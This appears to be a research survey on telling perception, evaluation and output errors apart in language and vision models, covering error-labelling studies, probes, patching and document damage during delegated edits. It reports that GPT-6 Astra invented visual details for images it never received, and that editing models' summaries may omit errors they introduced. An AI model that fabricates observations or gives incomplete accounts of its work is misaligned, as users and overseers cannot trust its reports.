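Suppose line 23 of the expense report says "Sancerre, $38". A model reads the word correctly but approves the report because it doesn't connect Sancerre, a French wine, with the policy's ban on alcohol. When the report and the policy appear twice in the prompt, the model makes the connection and rejects the report. In this case, rereading corrected an evaluation error.

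A lack of improvement also doesn't show that the model read the line correctly. A model that misreads "wine" as "wifi" and tends to repeat its misreadings may write "wifi" again when it takes a second look or describes the line in its own words, and its verdict would then stay wrong.

Different comparisons rule out different explanations:

| Comparison | What changes besides the accuracy of the reading |
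|---|---|
| Input twice or once | Length, computation, and what the model knows when it reads the second copy |
| Own transcript or none | Length, computation, the form of the input, and hints in the transcription prompt |
| Correct transcript or own transcript | Little, if both have the same format and level of detail |

The last comparison is the most informative. The results for LLaVA-1.5 on ACRE and GPT-5.1 on homework are relatively convincing because each model used both its own reading and a better one under similar conditions. To keep the comparison fair, the better transcript should not explain, emphasise or select anything that the model's own transcript doesn't. For example, adding "(a French wine)" after "Sancerre" would correct an evaluation error but make it look like a reading error.

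A tester can then look at each verdict that changed from wrong to right. A corrected misreading is a likely cause if the model's own transcript had "wifi" in the deciding line where the correct transcript has "wine", but an unlikely one if the model had already transcribed that line correctly. Leviathan and colleagues compared answers but not restatements, so it is unclear how much of their 47 gains came from corrected misreadings and how much from better use of a correct reading.

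## Classifying errors from models' written answers

In many studies, a person or another model reads each wrong answer and assigns the error to a category such as misreading, faulty reasoning or miscalculation. This takes less time and money than running the model again with better transcripts or repeated prompts.

Suppose a model wrongly approves three expense reports that contain wine. For the first it writes "line 23, wifi, $38: allowed", and for the second "line 23, wine, $38: allowed, because minibars are exempt". For the third it writes only "all items comply with the policy". A labeller who has the reports can call the first a perception error and the second an evaluation error. The third answer doesn't show what the model read, so the labeller has to guess if the scheme requires a cause for every failure.

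### Published counts

In October 2026, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, published a count of this kind for images and videos. (They are a different team from the Guo and colleagues who tested copying.) Their 522 questions concern things a scene implies but doesn't show outright, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People answered 93.1% correctly, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, 53.6%. Claude Opus 5 then assigned one main cause to each of 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models:

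| Family | Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (53%) | Misidentified an object, person or role | 19.9% |
| | Misjudged size, distance or fit | 12.2% |
| | Misread which way something faces | 12.0% |
| | Took an overlap in the picture for alignment in space | 9.1% |
| Inference of unseen facts (41%) | Missed the decisive cue | 21.3% |
| | Misread motion or the order of events | 7.9% |
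| | Misjudged an invisible quantity from its visible effects | 7.4% |
| | Misread intent, feeling or relationship | 4.4% |
| Reasoning (5%) | Three causes, such as misjudging a line of sight | 5.3% |
| None | Gave no definite answer | 0.6% |

These families don't match the division between perception errors and evaluation errors. A model that "missed the decisive cue" may not have perceived it, or may have perceived it but not treated it as important. Counting all these cases as perception errors would raise the perception share from 53% to 74%. However, deciding whether a car fits into a gap, or whether one object is directly above another, requires some judgement. Moving those two causes out of the perception family would lower its share to 32%.

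The labels also rest on little evidence. Claude Opus 5 received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, so it had to infer errors in reading a picture from the difference between the two answers. One question concerned a robot lying upside down and asked what would have to happen to the object for it to move by itself. GPT-6 Sol answered that it needed power and a program to drive its motors, but someone had to turn it over first. GPT-6 Sol may not have recognized that the robot was upside down, or it may have recognized this and still answered that it needed power.

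Across questions that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failures on a question were labelled with the same cause. Guo and colleagues conclude that failures depend on the task much more than on the model. However, the labeller saw the same question and reference answer for every model's answer, so failures on a question about whether something fits may be labelled "size or fit" whatever the model did.

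A test with image tools gives the labels some independent support. On 387 of the questions, the researchers compared single answers with answers from the same models running in agent software, where they could crop and enlarge the pictures. Failures fell from 944 to 759. Missed cues fell by 29% and misidentifications by 19%, as expected if many came from not looking closely enough. Cases of mistaking an overlap for alignment hardly changed, from 102 to 101, which makes sense because enlarging a flat picture doesn't add depth to it. But the tools were not the only difference, since the models in one of the two software packages also used 12 to 14 times as many reasoning tokens.

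Another approach is to write questions that each require only one skill, so that a wrong answer points to that skill. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions that people find easy, and attributes 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of the wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%.

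Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This supports their classification, because more reasoning can't easily recover a detail the model missed in the picture.

The 73% still depends on the choice of questions. Rojas reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image, so even a model that was equally likely to get every question wrong would make about 58% of its errors on questions with images. Also, the question each group started from was included only if at least one of five models got it wrong in at least one of four attempts. The test therefore has a higher proportion of material that models were already known to get wrong than ordinary use does.

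A model can also fail a question for several reasons even when the question targets one skill. One such question asks how many coffee mugs "in the forefront" have no steam rising from them. A model may overlook faint steam, lose count, or draw the line between foreground and background differently from the question's author. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) report this last problem in *HumanSightBench*. When they piloted their own visual test, many apparent perception failures turned out to come from questions that left something open, such as how to treat partly hidden objects or what to count as one unit. They rewrote these questions until independent annotators interpreted them consistently, but they still caution that a failure on their test doesn't establish its cause.

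Han and colleagues sorted errors on the text benchmark GSM8K and found that misunderstanding the question was the most common type, both with ordinary step-by-step thinking and with their instruction to read carefully. They cite an earlier study that attributed more than 60% of GSM8K errors to misunderstanding.

But a model can misunderstand a question that it has read correctly. For example, it can copy "25% more than Tom" correctly and then calculate 25% of Tom's amount, which is closer to an evaluation error. Han and colleagues suspect that the misunderstandings that remained after careful reading come from gaps in the model's knowledge. They don't report who assigned the labels or how consistently, so although the count shows that arithmetic was not the main problem, we can't tell from it how often the model misread words or numbers.

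### When one failure fits several categories

All these counts force each failure into one category. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, set out to produce a similar count but ended up testing the method. The study examines "Compositional Collapse", its term for when a model notices a necessary part of a problem, such as a rate that changes partway through, and later drops or misapplies it. That is an evaluation error, so the results apply to counts of misreadings only by analogy.

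Twelve models gave 1,546 wrong answers to school mathematics problems in 11 languages. For each wrong answer, Claude Sonnet 5 received the problem, the correct answer and the model's response, and looked separately for evidence of three types of failure. A program then checked the types in a fixed order and assigned the answer the first type for which Claude Sonnet 5 had quoted evidence.

For 50.1% of the failures, the inspector quoted evidence of more than one type. Nearly all of these combined Collapse with "Reasoning Drift", in which the early steps are correct but a later error makes the rest wrong. The two descriptions often fit the same event. For example, a model that mentions a discount at the start but omits it from the final sum has both dropped a detail it identified and gone wrong after a correct beginning.

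When the program checked for Collapse first, Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models. When it checked for Drift first, Drift was the most common in eleven of them. Across the six possible orders of checking, Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, although the answers and the quoted evidence stayed the same.

Counting misreadings requires the same choice. Suppose a model reads "wine" as "beer" on line 23 and then approves the expense because it believes minibars are exempt. This is a perception error if each failure is assigned to the earliest mistake, as in the study of ARC puzzles, but an evaluation error if it is assigned to the mistake that led to the wrong verdict, because beer is also alcohol and the misreading didn't affect the outcome.

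### Whether raters agree on the cause

Beesetty also had native speakers of the 11 languages judge 179 of the responses, and compared their judgements with the inspector's. The measure was **Cohen's kappa**, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*

Here *pₒ* is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their number of yeses and noes but assigned them to cases at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict.

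On whether the answer was correct, kappa was 0.932. The speakers then considered the 142 responses they had judged wrong, and decided whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. These are the results:

| | Inspector: yes | Inspector: no |
|---|---|---|
| Native speaker: yes | 38 | 14 |
| Native speaker: no | 56 | 34 |

The inspector and the speakers agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 responses, so the observed agreement *pₒ* is 0.507. The inspector answered yes in 66.2% of cases and the speakers in 36.6%, so chance alone would give *pₑ* = 0.662 × 0.366 + 0.338 × 0.634 = 0.457. Kappa is therefore only 0.093. Although the raters agreed almost perfectly that the answers were wrong, they agreed on why only slightly more often than expected by chance.

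To test whether the category was too vague for anyone to apply, Beesetty had a second group of native speakers label the same 142 responses. On the 121 that the second group didn't mark as unclear, the two groups agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.659, while neither group's kappa with the inspector exceeded 0.094. People could apply the category fairly consistently, so the problem was with the inspector.

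The low agreement came mainly from the inspector's instructions. Beesetty gave the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, the exact wording the people had received. On the 106 responses that both the model and the people gave a definite label, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636. The original prompt used a broader definition that included "invented" details. It also asked for evidence of every failure type instead of asking one yes-or-no question, gave no example, and told the inspector to judge against the reference answer. The experiment changed all of these together, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

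A labelling model can therefore come close to human consistency, at least on clear cases. Agreement among the people was lower, at 0.467, if every "unclear" counted as a yes. They had all received the same definition and example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading of the category. Their agreement shows that others can repeat the labelling, but not that the labels identify what went wrong inside the model that made the error.

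### A fault in the question

Part of the inspector's excess of "yes" answers came from a defective problem. In the English version, Ibrahim has dogs that each have "13 puppies with spots", and the model must work out what percentage of all the animals have spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out "with spots", which changed the correct answer to 11%. The reference answer was still 89%, and all twelve models scored zero on the faulty versions.

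Of the 32 responses to the faulty versions, the inspector found 27 in which a model noticed a detail and then dropped it, while the two groups of people found 4 and 8. In one case, the inspector faulted a model for not treating Ibrahim's puppies as spotted, although there was nothing about spots in the Bengali text.

A labeller studying misreadings could make the same mistake by comparing the answer of 11% with the reference of 89% and concluding that the model overlooked the spots. Comparing the model's restatement with the text it received would show that it had read the problem correctly.

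### Checks that make a count usable

Beesetty recommends four checks, all of which also suit counts of misreadings:

- **Report overlaps.** Let a failure carry several labels, and publish the share that has more than one.
- **Change the order.** If each failure must have a single label, repeat the assignment with the categories in a different order. If the ranking changes, report how many failures show evidence of each type instead.
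- **Compare with people.** Have people label a shared sample that includes the hard cases. A second person per item helps show whether the category or the labelling model is at fault.
- **Investigate lopsided disagreement.** If the model finds one type of error much more often than people do, read the items responsible before reporting a rate.

The agreement figure must measure whether graders agree on the cause of the error. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo and colleagues had three models grade answers, and the kappa was at least 0.92, but it measured agreement on whether answers met the marking criteria. Beesetty's results show that graders can agree on this and still have almost no agreement on causes.

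Beesetty points out that poor agreement on individual answers doesn't necessarily make the totals wrong, because two raters can label answers differently and still arrive at similar percentages. Such totals may be good enough for comparing models, but a tester who wants to fix particular failures needs correct individual labels.

To identify perception errors, the labeller also needs to check what the model claims to have read against the original image or document. Labellers can put answers such as "all items comply with the policy" in an "unclear" category.

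### What a written answer shows about perception

Even consistent labels depend on what the model wrote, and a model can describe things it never received. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra their 522 questions without the images and videos, and told it to say when it lacked the information to answer. It still answered 6.6% correctly, sometimes with invented visual details. When asked what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, it named a flash flood and cited exposed roots, uprooted trees and broken logs. A labeller who saw only this answer would probably think it described the picture.

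Invented details can make the cause of a wrong answer look clearer than it is. Another question, asked with the image, was whether the chains between some horses and a plough were bearing its weight. GPT-6 Astra answered no, because the chains "hang slack in drooping curves", but they were taut. The answer suggests that the model misread the image, though it may have settled on "no" for another reason and added a description to match, in which case the description resulted from the error rather than causing it.

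A full reasoning trace gives the labeller more evidence, especially if the description comes well before the verdict, but it too may be incomplete. A simple control is to ask the same question several times without the image. If the model keeps describing slack chains, the description probably comes from the wording of the question or from what is typical in such scenes, and is weak evidence of what the model took from the image.

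## What models' internal states show

An answer such as "all items comply with the policy" doesn't show a labeller what the model read. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, researchers can also record its **activations**, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at every layer as it produces the answer. If the activations encode the wine on line 23 of the expense report and the model still approves it, a simple misreading is less likely.

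### Probes, attention maps and patching

To build a **probe** (a simple classifier) for alcohol, a tester could run the model on a thousand expense reports, half of which list alcohol, and record the activations just before each verdict. The probe learns a weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum is high for reports with alcohol and low for the rest. If it also sorts new reports correctly, the activations contain information about alcohol, but the model may not use it. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

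Many studies score probes by **AUC**, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen report with alcohol a higher score than a randomly chosen report without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AUC of 0.96 therefore doesn't mean 96% accuracy.

An **attention map** shows how much weight the model gave to each part of the input. It can show that the model drew on line 23, but not what information it took from that line. For example, a model can attend strongly to the word "wine" and still process it as "wifi".

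**Activation patching** tests whether a model's activations at a chosen layer affect its verdict. The tester runs the model on two inputs, such as a report that mentions wine and the same report with water instead, then copies activations at that layer from one run into the other. If the verdict changes, the activations there influence it. But the copied information comes from the other run, so a changed verdict doesn't prove that the patched run already contained it.

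### A model that always says yes

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on 1,200 logic problems. Each problem listed premises and a candidate conclusion, and the model had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid one by a single edit, usually one that reversed a statement's meaning.

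The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet a probe on its activations reached an AUC of 0.96 and classified 90% of the conclusions correctly. The researchers always tested the probe on logical structures absent from its training data.

Much of this information also reached the model's output. Villuri and colleagues took the difference between the logarithms of the model's probabilities for the two answers:

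*m = log P(YES) − log P(NO)*

The model answers YES whenever this margin *m* is above zero, which it was for every problem. But the margin was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, and it separated the two with an AUC of 0.89 without any probe.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the ability to discriminate from the **decision threshold**, the level of evidence at which someone says yes. Two auditors who are equally good at telling honest expense reports from false ones can differ greatly in accuracy if one flags a report at the slightest suspicion and the other almost never flags one.

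The standard measure of discrimination is *d′* ("d-prime"), the distance between the average scores of the two groups, divided by the spread within each group:

*d′ = (average for valid − average for invalid) / standard deviation*

If both groups follow bell curves of equal width and equal size, *d′* determines the AUC and the best accuracy that any threshold can achieve:

*AUC = Φ(d′/√2)* and *best accuracy = Φ(d′/2)*

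Here *Φ(z)* is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. For Qwen3-0.6B's margins, *d′* was 1.72, which gives an AUC of 0.89 and a best accuracy of about 81%.

The model fell far short of that best accuracy because its threshold was too low. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model answered YES even to invalid conclusions. Villuri and colleagues estimated a better threshold from 29 of the 30 logical structures, applied it to the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. The new threshold was about 2.93, which means accepting a conclusion only if YES is at least about 19 times as probable as NO. This change raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, the highest the formula allows.

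Giving the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect. The average margin moved from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost zero, and accuracy rose to 82%, but the AUC barely changed. The examples apparently corrected the threshold more than they improved the model's logic. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%. No threshold on the original margins could have reached that accuracy, so reasoning must have improved discrimination as well.

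The wording of a prompt can also move the threshold. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and order of options, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero. When the average was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was close to chance, however well the margins separated the two groups. A tester who gets the same verdict for every expense report should compare the probabilities behind the verdicts before concluding that the model can't tell the reports apart.

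Part of the probe's success was unrelated to logic. A probe still reached an AUC of 0.82 with the premises removed, probably because many of the edited conclusions sounded implausible. A stricter test used conclusions that swapped who did what but kept the same words. The AUC on these was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them, so the model must have used the premises.

Larger models of the same family had a different problem:

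| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model lost accuracy because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the verdict from the margin avoided these output errors. The always-YES failure is an output error if the ranking of the conclusions counts as the model's verdict, but an evaluation error if choosing the threshold is part of judging.

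Villuri and colleagues propose comparing the probe with the margin to find out why a model's answers are uninformative:

- If the margin separates right from wrong, the threshold is at fault.
- If only the probe does, the activations contain information that the answer doesn't reflect.
- If neither does, there is no sign that the model worked out the verdict.

In another task, an ant moves around a grid and the model must say whether a stated final position is correct. Qwen3-0.6B again always said YES. On routes of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe, so they recovered almost no information about whether the position was correct. On routes of two or three moves, the AUC was 0.59 for the margin and 0.70 for the probe.

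On the logic problems, the probe added little to what the margin already showed, especially in the larger models. That is useful in practice because some commercial services return token probabilities but not activations. The study covers only models with up to 8 billion parameters on artificial tasks, so larger models may behave differently.

### A right value behind a wrong answer

Threshold errors are easiest to see in yes-or-no questions, but *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) studies a task with about 50 possible answers. For example, a prompt might assign "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2, with filler text after each, and the model then has to give the value of KEY1.

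The errors were of two kinds. Sometimes the model wrote something that was not one of the possible answers, but more often it wrote the wrong possible answer, such as "banana". With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered only 20% of the questions correctly, and 64% of its errors were of the second kind. On those errors, a probe on the last layer identified the correct word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for random guessing among all the words.

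That was the best of four results. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe identified the correct word in 39% of the errors. In a harder version, which gave the same key several values and asked for the first, the figures were 35% and 12%.

The 2% baseline may also be too low. It assumes all 50 words are equally likely, but the activations may encode which words were prominent in the prompt. A probe could use that to narrow the options without any information about which word belonged to KEY1. A stricter baseline would be the accuracy of guessing only among the words that appeared in the prompt.

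Activation patching, which copies activations from runs with a correct answer into runs with a wrong one, gave some evidence about where the answer went wrong. In three model families, late attention layers tended to restore the correct word, while late feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, tended to push the output towards the wrong one. The correct value may therefore have reached the position where the model answers and then been outweighed by a wrong one.

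If so, some of these errors are closer to output errors than to perception errors. A tester who saw only the answer would assume the model had looked up the wrong key, such as by taking the amount from the wrong taxi ride in an expense report.

Karim and colleagues also repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. The model could therefore do the task when the value was nearby, but this doesn't show that the value was already available in the failed runs, because a nearby reminder would also help a model that no longer had that information.

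### Looking at the right part of a picture

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used attention maps to test whether models overlook the evidence in pictures. They used questions about documents, receipts and photographs for which people had already marked the region containing the answer. Early layers attended mainly to the text of the question. Later layers concentrated on small parts of the picture and gave the marked region much more attention than the rest, even when the model's answer was wrong.

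Liu and colleagues conclude that the models often perceive the evidence but fail to use it. The attention maps support a weaker claim, that the models often drew on the right region. This doesn't establish that they recognised what was there, just as a radiologist can look at a nodule without recognising it.

Using the maps to darken the areas of the picture that had received little attention raised the share of exactly correct answers in all eight models tested, by 3.6 to 11.1 percentage points. Simply telling the models to look at the evidence changed the score by less than one point.

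The gain may have come from models giving more weight to evidence they had already read, or from the darkening removing distractions and helping them read it correctly for the first time. The researchers had trouble extracting attention from four of the eight models, so for those they used attention maps from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL. One of these four had the largest gain, which shows that the highlighted region was useful, but not that the model had found that region by itself.

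### A weak signal in chest X-rays

A medical example shows how much the strength of the internal signal matters. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked models whether chest X-rays showed a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that can be fatal if untreated. Half of the 864 images did. Two of the models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, answered "no" every time and gave fluent, specific explanations. Qwen2.5-VL would describe the sign of a collapsed lung and then state that it was absent.

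The researchers measured the AUC of each model's yes–no margin and trained probes on the last layer. They repeated the probe test on a second set of images, SIIM-ACR, in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax:

| Model | Cases found | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | AUC of the probe, SIIM-ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu | 67% | 0.841 | 0.786 | 0.851 |
| MedGemma | 38% | 0.795 | 0.819 | 0.891 |
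| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 0% | 0.641 | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0% | 0.586 | 0.545 | 0.716 |

The two failing models had some information about the pneumothorax, but less than the two that worked. Kale and Bajwa describe the pneumothorax as present internally but suppressed at the output, and suggest that a correction at the output might be enough.

The paper's figures make that unlikely for the first set of images. By the formula above, Qwen's AUC of 0.586 corresponds to a best accuracy of about 56%, so moving its threshold would bring it only slightly above chance. For HuatuoGPT-Vision, the best accuracy would be about 60%. The probes also did no better than the margins of these two models, so there is no sign that the models detect more internally than their outputs show. Most of their failure probably comes from poor perception, and the threshold hides the little they do detect.

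Probes at every layer also showed that information about the pneumothorax was strongest in the late layers of the working models, whereas in the failing models it was strongest early and faded towards the output. For Qwen, however, the decline was within the margin of error, from an AUC of 0.58 at the best layer (chosen without using the test images) to 0.55 at the last layer.

The probes may also have detected chest drains rather than the pneumothorax itself. Many patients with a pneumothorax have a drain, which is easier to see than the edge of a collapsed lung. When Kale and Bajwa kept only the 92 positive images without a visible drain, Lingshu's AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.60, and both failing models dropped below 0.5. The researchers regard the second set as decisive because radiologists confirmed each case. However, an image with the collapsed area outlined can also show a drain, so the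 higher figures on that set could still partly reflect drains.

### Decodable information may go unused

As the drains example shows, any probe may separate two groups by something the model doesn't use when it answers. Researchers can check for this in several ways.

One way to check a probe's result is to test whether the information it finds is simply a property of the input. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark of sensor readings from industrial robots, includes such a check. When asked whether a robot was behaving abnormally, Qwen3-4B always answered yes and was right 37% of the time, while a probe on its activations was right 83% of the time. This resembles the result for the always-YES model in the logic test, but a classifier given only simple statistics of the sensor readings, such as averages and maxima, was also right 83% of the time, and a probe on an untrained network with random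 weights reached 84%. The probe therefore gives no evidence that the model had learned to recognise faults, because any network that passes its input along will contain the same information.

Researchers can also check whether the information in a model's internal states predicts its behaviour. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models arithmetic problems with several steps and secretly replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. Probes detected the altered context with an AUC of at least 0.98 in all five models. Among the altered problems, the same probes could not predict whether the final answer would be wrong, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.53. These figures for predicting wrong answers are imprecise because the alteration lowered accuracy by only 4 to 8 points, so it caused few wrong answers.

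In a follow-up, Goel and colleagues had the model recalculate the altered result. The probe then flagged an error in 32–39% of cases, down from 96–100%, but the answers did not improve accordingly. The researchers therefore claim only that the activations contain information about the error, not that this information influences the answer.

The most thorough test of the objection is *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* by Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), a different team from the Dai and colleagues who studied ambiguous photographs. The models see a grid of cards. Each card gives an item's cost, weight, colour and type, and lists the items compatible with it. In the hardest version, a model must pick three of eight items that fit the budgets, satisfy rules about colour and type, and are all compatible. Only one of the 56 possible combinations is valid.

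With the whole grid in view, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered every question about the individual cards correctly in 362 of 400 problems, but it found the valid combination in only 5.8% of those 362. Four models succeeded in 66–98% of cases when the prompt described the three target items and they only had to name them, but in only 6–13% when they had to select the items themselves, so difficulty in finding the cards was not the main obstacle.

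The researchers then trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to classify whether each item belonged to the valid combination. On problems with eight cards, the average AUC was between 0.69 and 0.73, depending on the model. Probes trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly reached only 0.52 to 0.61.

Dai and colleagues do not conclude that the models had found the solution and failed to report it. Each probe classifies one item by itself, so its predictions may not form a combination that satisfies all the rules. The model may also not use the information. And a probe could be fairly accurate even if the model's internal states held no trace of the solution, since a cheap, light item in the required colour is probably more likely to be part of the solution.

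For the patching test, the researchers made one wrong item look attractive by giving it a low cost, a low weight and the required colour, but left it incompatible with the others. The valid combination stayed the same. They kept the pairs in which the model solved the original problem and failed the altered one, then copied activations from the original run into the run on the altered problem. As a control, they copied activations from a run on an unrelated, unaltered problem.

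These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 99 problems with four cards, when the researchers replaced the activations for the whole prompt:

| Layer (of 0 to 35) | Correct after copying from the matching run | Correct after copying from an unrelated run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.0% | 0% |
| 27 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

At layer 24, the matching run still restored 87.9% of the answers. The success at layer 0 is expected because replacing everything that early is almost the same as showing the model the original picture. The sharp drop between layers 24 and 27 is more informative. By then, the positions where the model writes its answer probably already contain the necessary information from the prompt, so changing the prompt's activations comes too late.

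Copying only part of the prompt showed where the useful information was. At layer 0, replacing the picture's positions restored nearly all the answers, while replacing the text's positions restored none. By layer 24, replacing either one alone had a moderate effect, and replacing both worked much better. Information from the picture had apparently spread to the text's positions.

These patches show that the activations influence the choice, and roughly up to which layer they do so. Every restored answer came from a run that had succeeded, so the patches don't show that the failed run contained the right choice. The paper's appendix still describes the models as failing to convert solution information into an answer, which is a stronger claim than the experiments support.

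A test that doesn't use activations gives better evidence of the cause. Dai and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-3B transcribe the eight cards and then choose from its own transcript. It found the valid combination 5.3% of the time. An ordinary program that tried every combination from the same transcripts succeeded 92.3% of the time. At least nine in ten transcripts therefore contained the information needed, so nearly all of the model's failures were evaluation errors.

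The program's success depends on complete transcripts. Gemma-3-4B usually left out some cards, and the program then solved only 0.5% of the problems. The instruction to answer immediately also contributed to the failures. When a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, could first work through the items and rules in writing, its success rate rose from 5.6% to 48.2%.

### Telling the input from other internal states

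The studies so far looked in the activations for information that came from the input. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), first released by Anthropic in October 2025, describes an experiment that instead added information that was not in the input. While Claude models processed a sentence, Lindsey injected the activation pattern for an unrelated concept. The models could often name the injected concept when asked what they were thinking about, and could still repeat the sentence correctly.

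The models could therefore distinguish the text, at least to some extent, from something else that was active at the same positions. This matters for prior-driven errors, such as writing "Hilton" for "Hliton", because an expectation in the activations does not inevitably overwrite the input. A model may be able to report either one, depending on the request. A correct restatement also doesn't show that the activations contained only the input. The wrong idea could be present while the model copies the text perfectly, and still affect a later verdict.

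The two requests may rely on different mechanisms. Induction heads can repeat a sentence by matching and copying its tokens, while naming a concept requires information about meaning. If they do rely on different mechanisms, a model could succeed at both requests without comparing its input with its internal state.

Lindsey's artificial injection also differs from an ordinary misreading because the added concept had nothing to do with the sentence, whereas "Hilton" is close to the name on the receipt and fits the context. It may be much harder for a model to separate the input from an expectation that the input triggered.

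The experiment also doesn't show that a model can reliably report on its own state. In a separate test, models had to notice that a concept had been injected. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did so in only about 20% of trials, according to *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

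## Altered content in editing, quotation and automated judging

People who use language models at work can rarely inspect a model's activations. They get an edited file, a quotation or a grade, and need to know whether the model changed anything it should have preserved. Researchers have studied this by simulating office work, auditing chatbots' answers and reviewing earlier studies. This evidence is closer to ordinary use than copying tests, but it seldom shows whether a model misread the material, misjudged it or wrote it out wrongly.

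### Damage over repeated edits

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) simulated long editing jobs. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each of its 310 test cases contains a real document, 5 to 10 editing tasks and some related files that the tasks don't require.

Checking an edited document normally requires a correct version for comparison. Laban and colleagues avoided needing one by choosing edits that a model can undo. In one case, the model splits an organisation's ledger into files by type of expense. In a new session, it receives those files and merges them back into one ledger, ordered by date. If it makes no mistakes, the result is equivalent to the original. Ten round trips make 20 edits, each in its own session.

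For each domain, a program breaks the document into parts and computes a similarity score. Ingredients and steps each count for 40% of a recipe's score, and tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g does not.

These are the results for five of the 19 models. A "large failure" is a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points:

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a large failure within 2 edits | Runs with a large failure within 20 edits |
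|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 18.5% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 77.2% | 96.4% |

The three best models lost about 25 points on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50. The score gives some parts of a document more weight than others, so a 25-point loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words or entries were wrong, although Laban and colleagues describe it as a quarter of the document's content. Python code was the only domain in which most models still scored at least 98 after 20 edits.

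Large failures caused 81–97% of the damage, depending on the model. In other rounds, the models often restored the document almost perfectly. A user who checked only GPT-5.4's first round trip would have found no large failure in 86% of runs, although more than half of the runs had one by the end.

Rare errors accumulate because each session starts from the output of the last. Suppose a model sorts the expense report by category and changes "$38" to "$83" on line 23. Even if the next session copies "$83" perfectly, the error remains, because nothing in its input shows that the amount was once different. Early errors can also make a later edit impossible, for example by removing the entries it concerns.

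Damage grew faster when the edits varied. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 87 after repeating the same edit and its reversal ten times, but 67 when the edits varied. Longer documents were also damaged more. After 20 edits, its score was 91 for documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60 for documents of about 10,000.

Laban and colleagues point out that a low score doesn't show whether the error arose in the edit or in its reversal. The score can also miss evaluation errors, because it measures how well content survives. If a model files a wine purchase under "office supplies" and later merges all the files by date, the ledger comes back intact.

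These models were released in early 2026 or earlier. GPT-5.4 came out 16 months after the version of GPT-4o in the table and scored far higher, so current models may do even better.

### Why a model's own summary may not reveal the damage

After editing a file, an assistant often lists what it changed. If it miscopied "$38" as "$83" while sorting expenses, without detecting the error, it will probably report only the sorting. A summary written in a later session is even less likely to mention the error, because the original amount is no longer available for comparison. The models in Cetoli's experiment almost never identified swapped words in their own answers, even though those words were still in their context.

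Counting the entries may not help either. For 38 of the domains, Laban and colleagues divided the damage into deleted and corrupted content:

- *coverage = min(entries returned / original entries, 1)*
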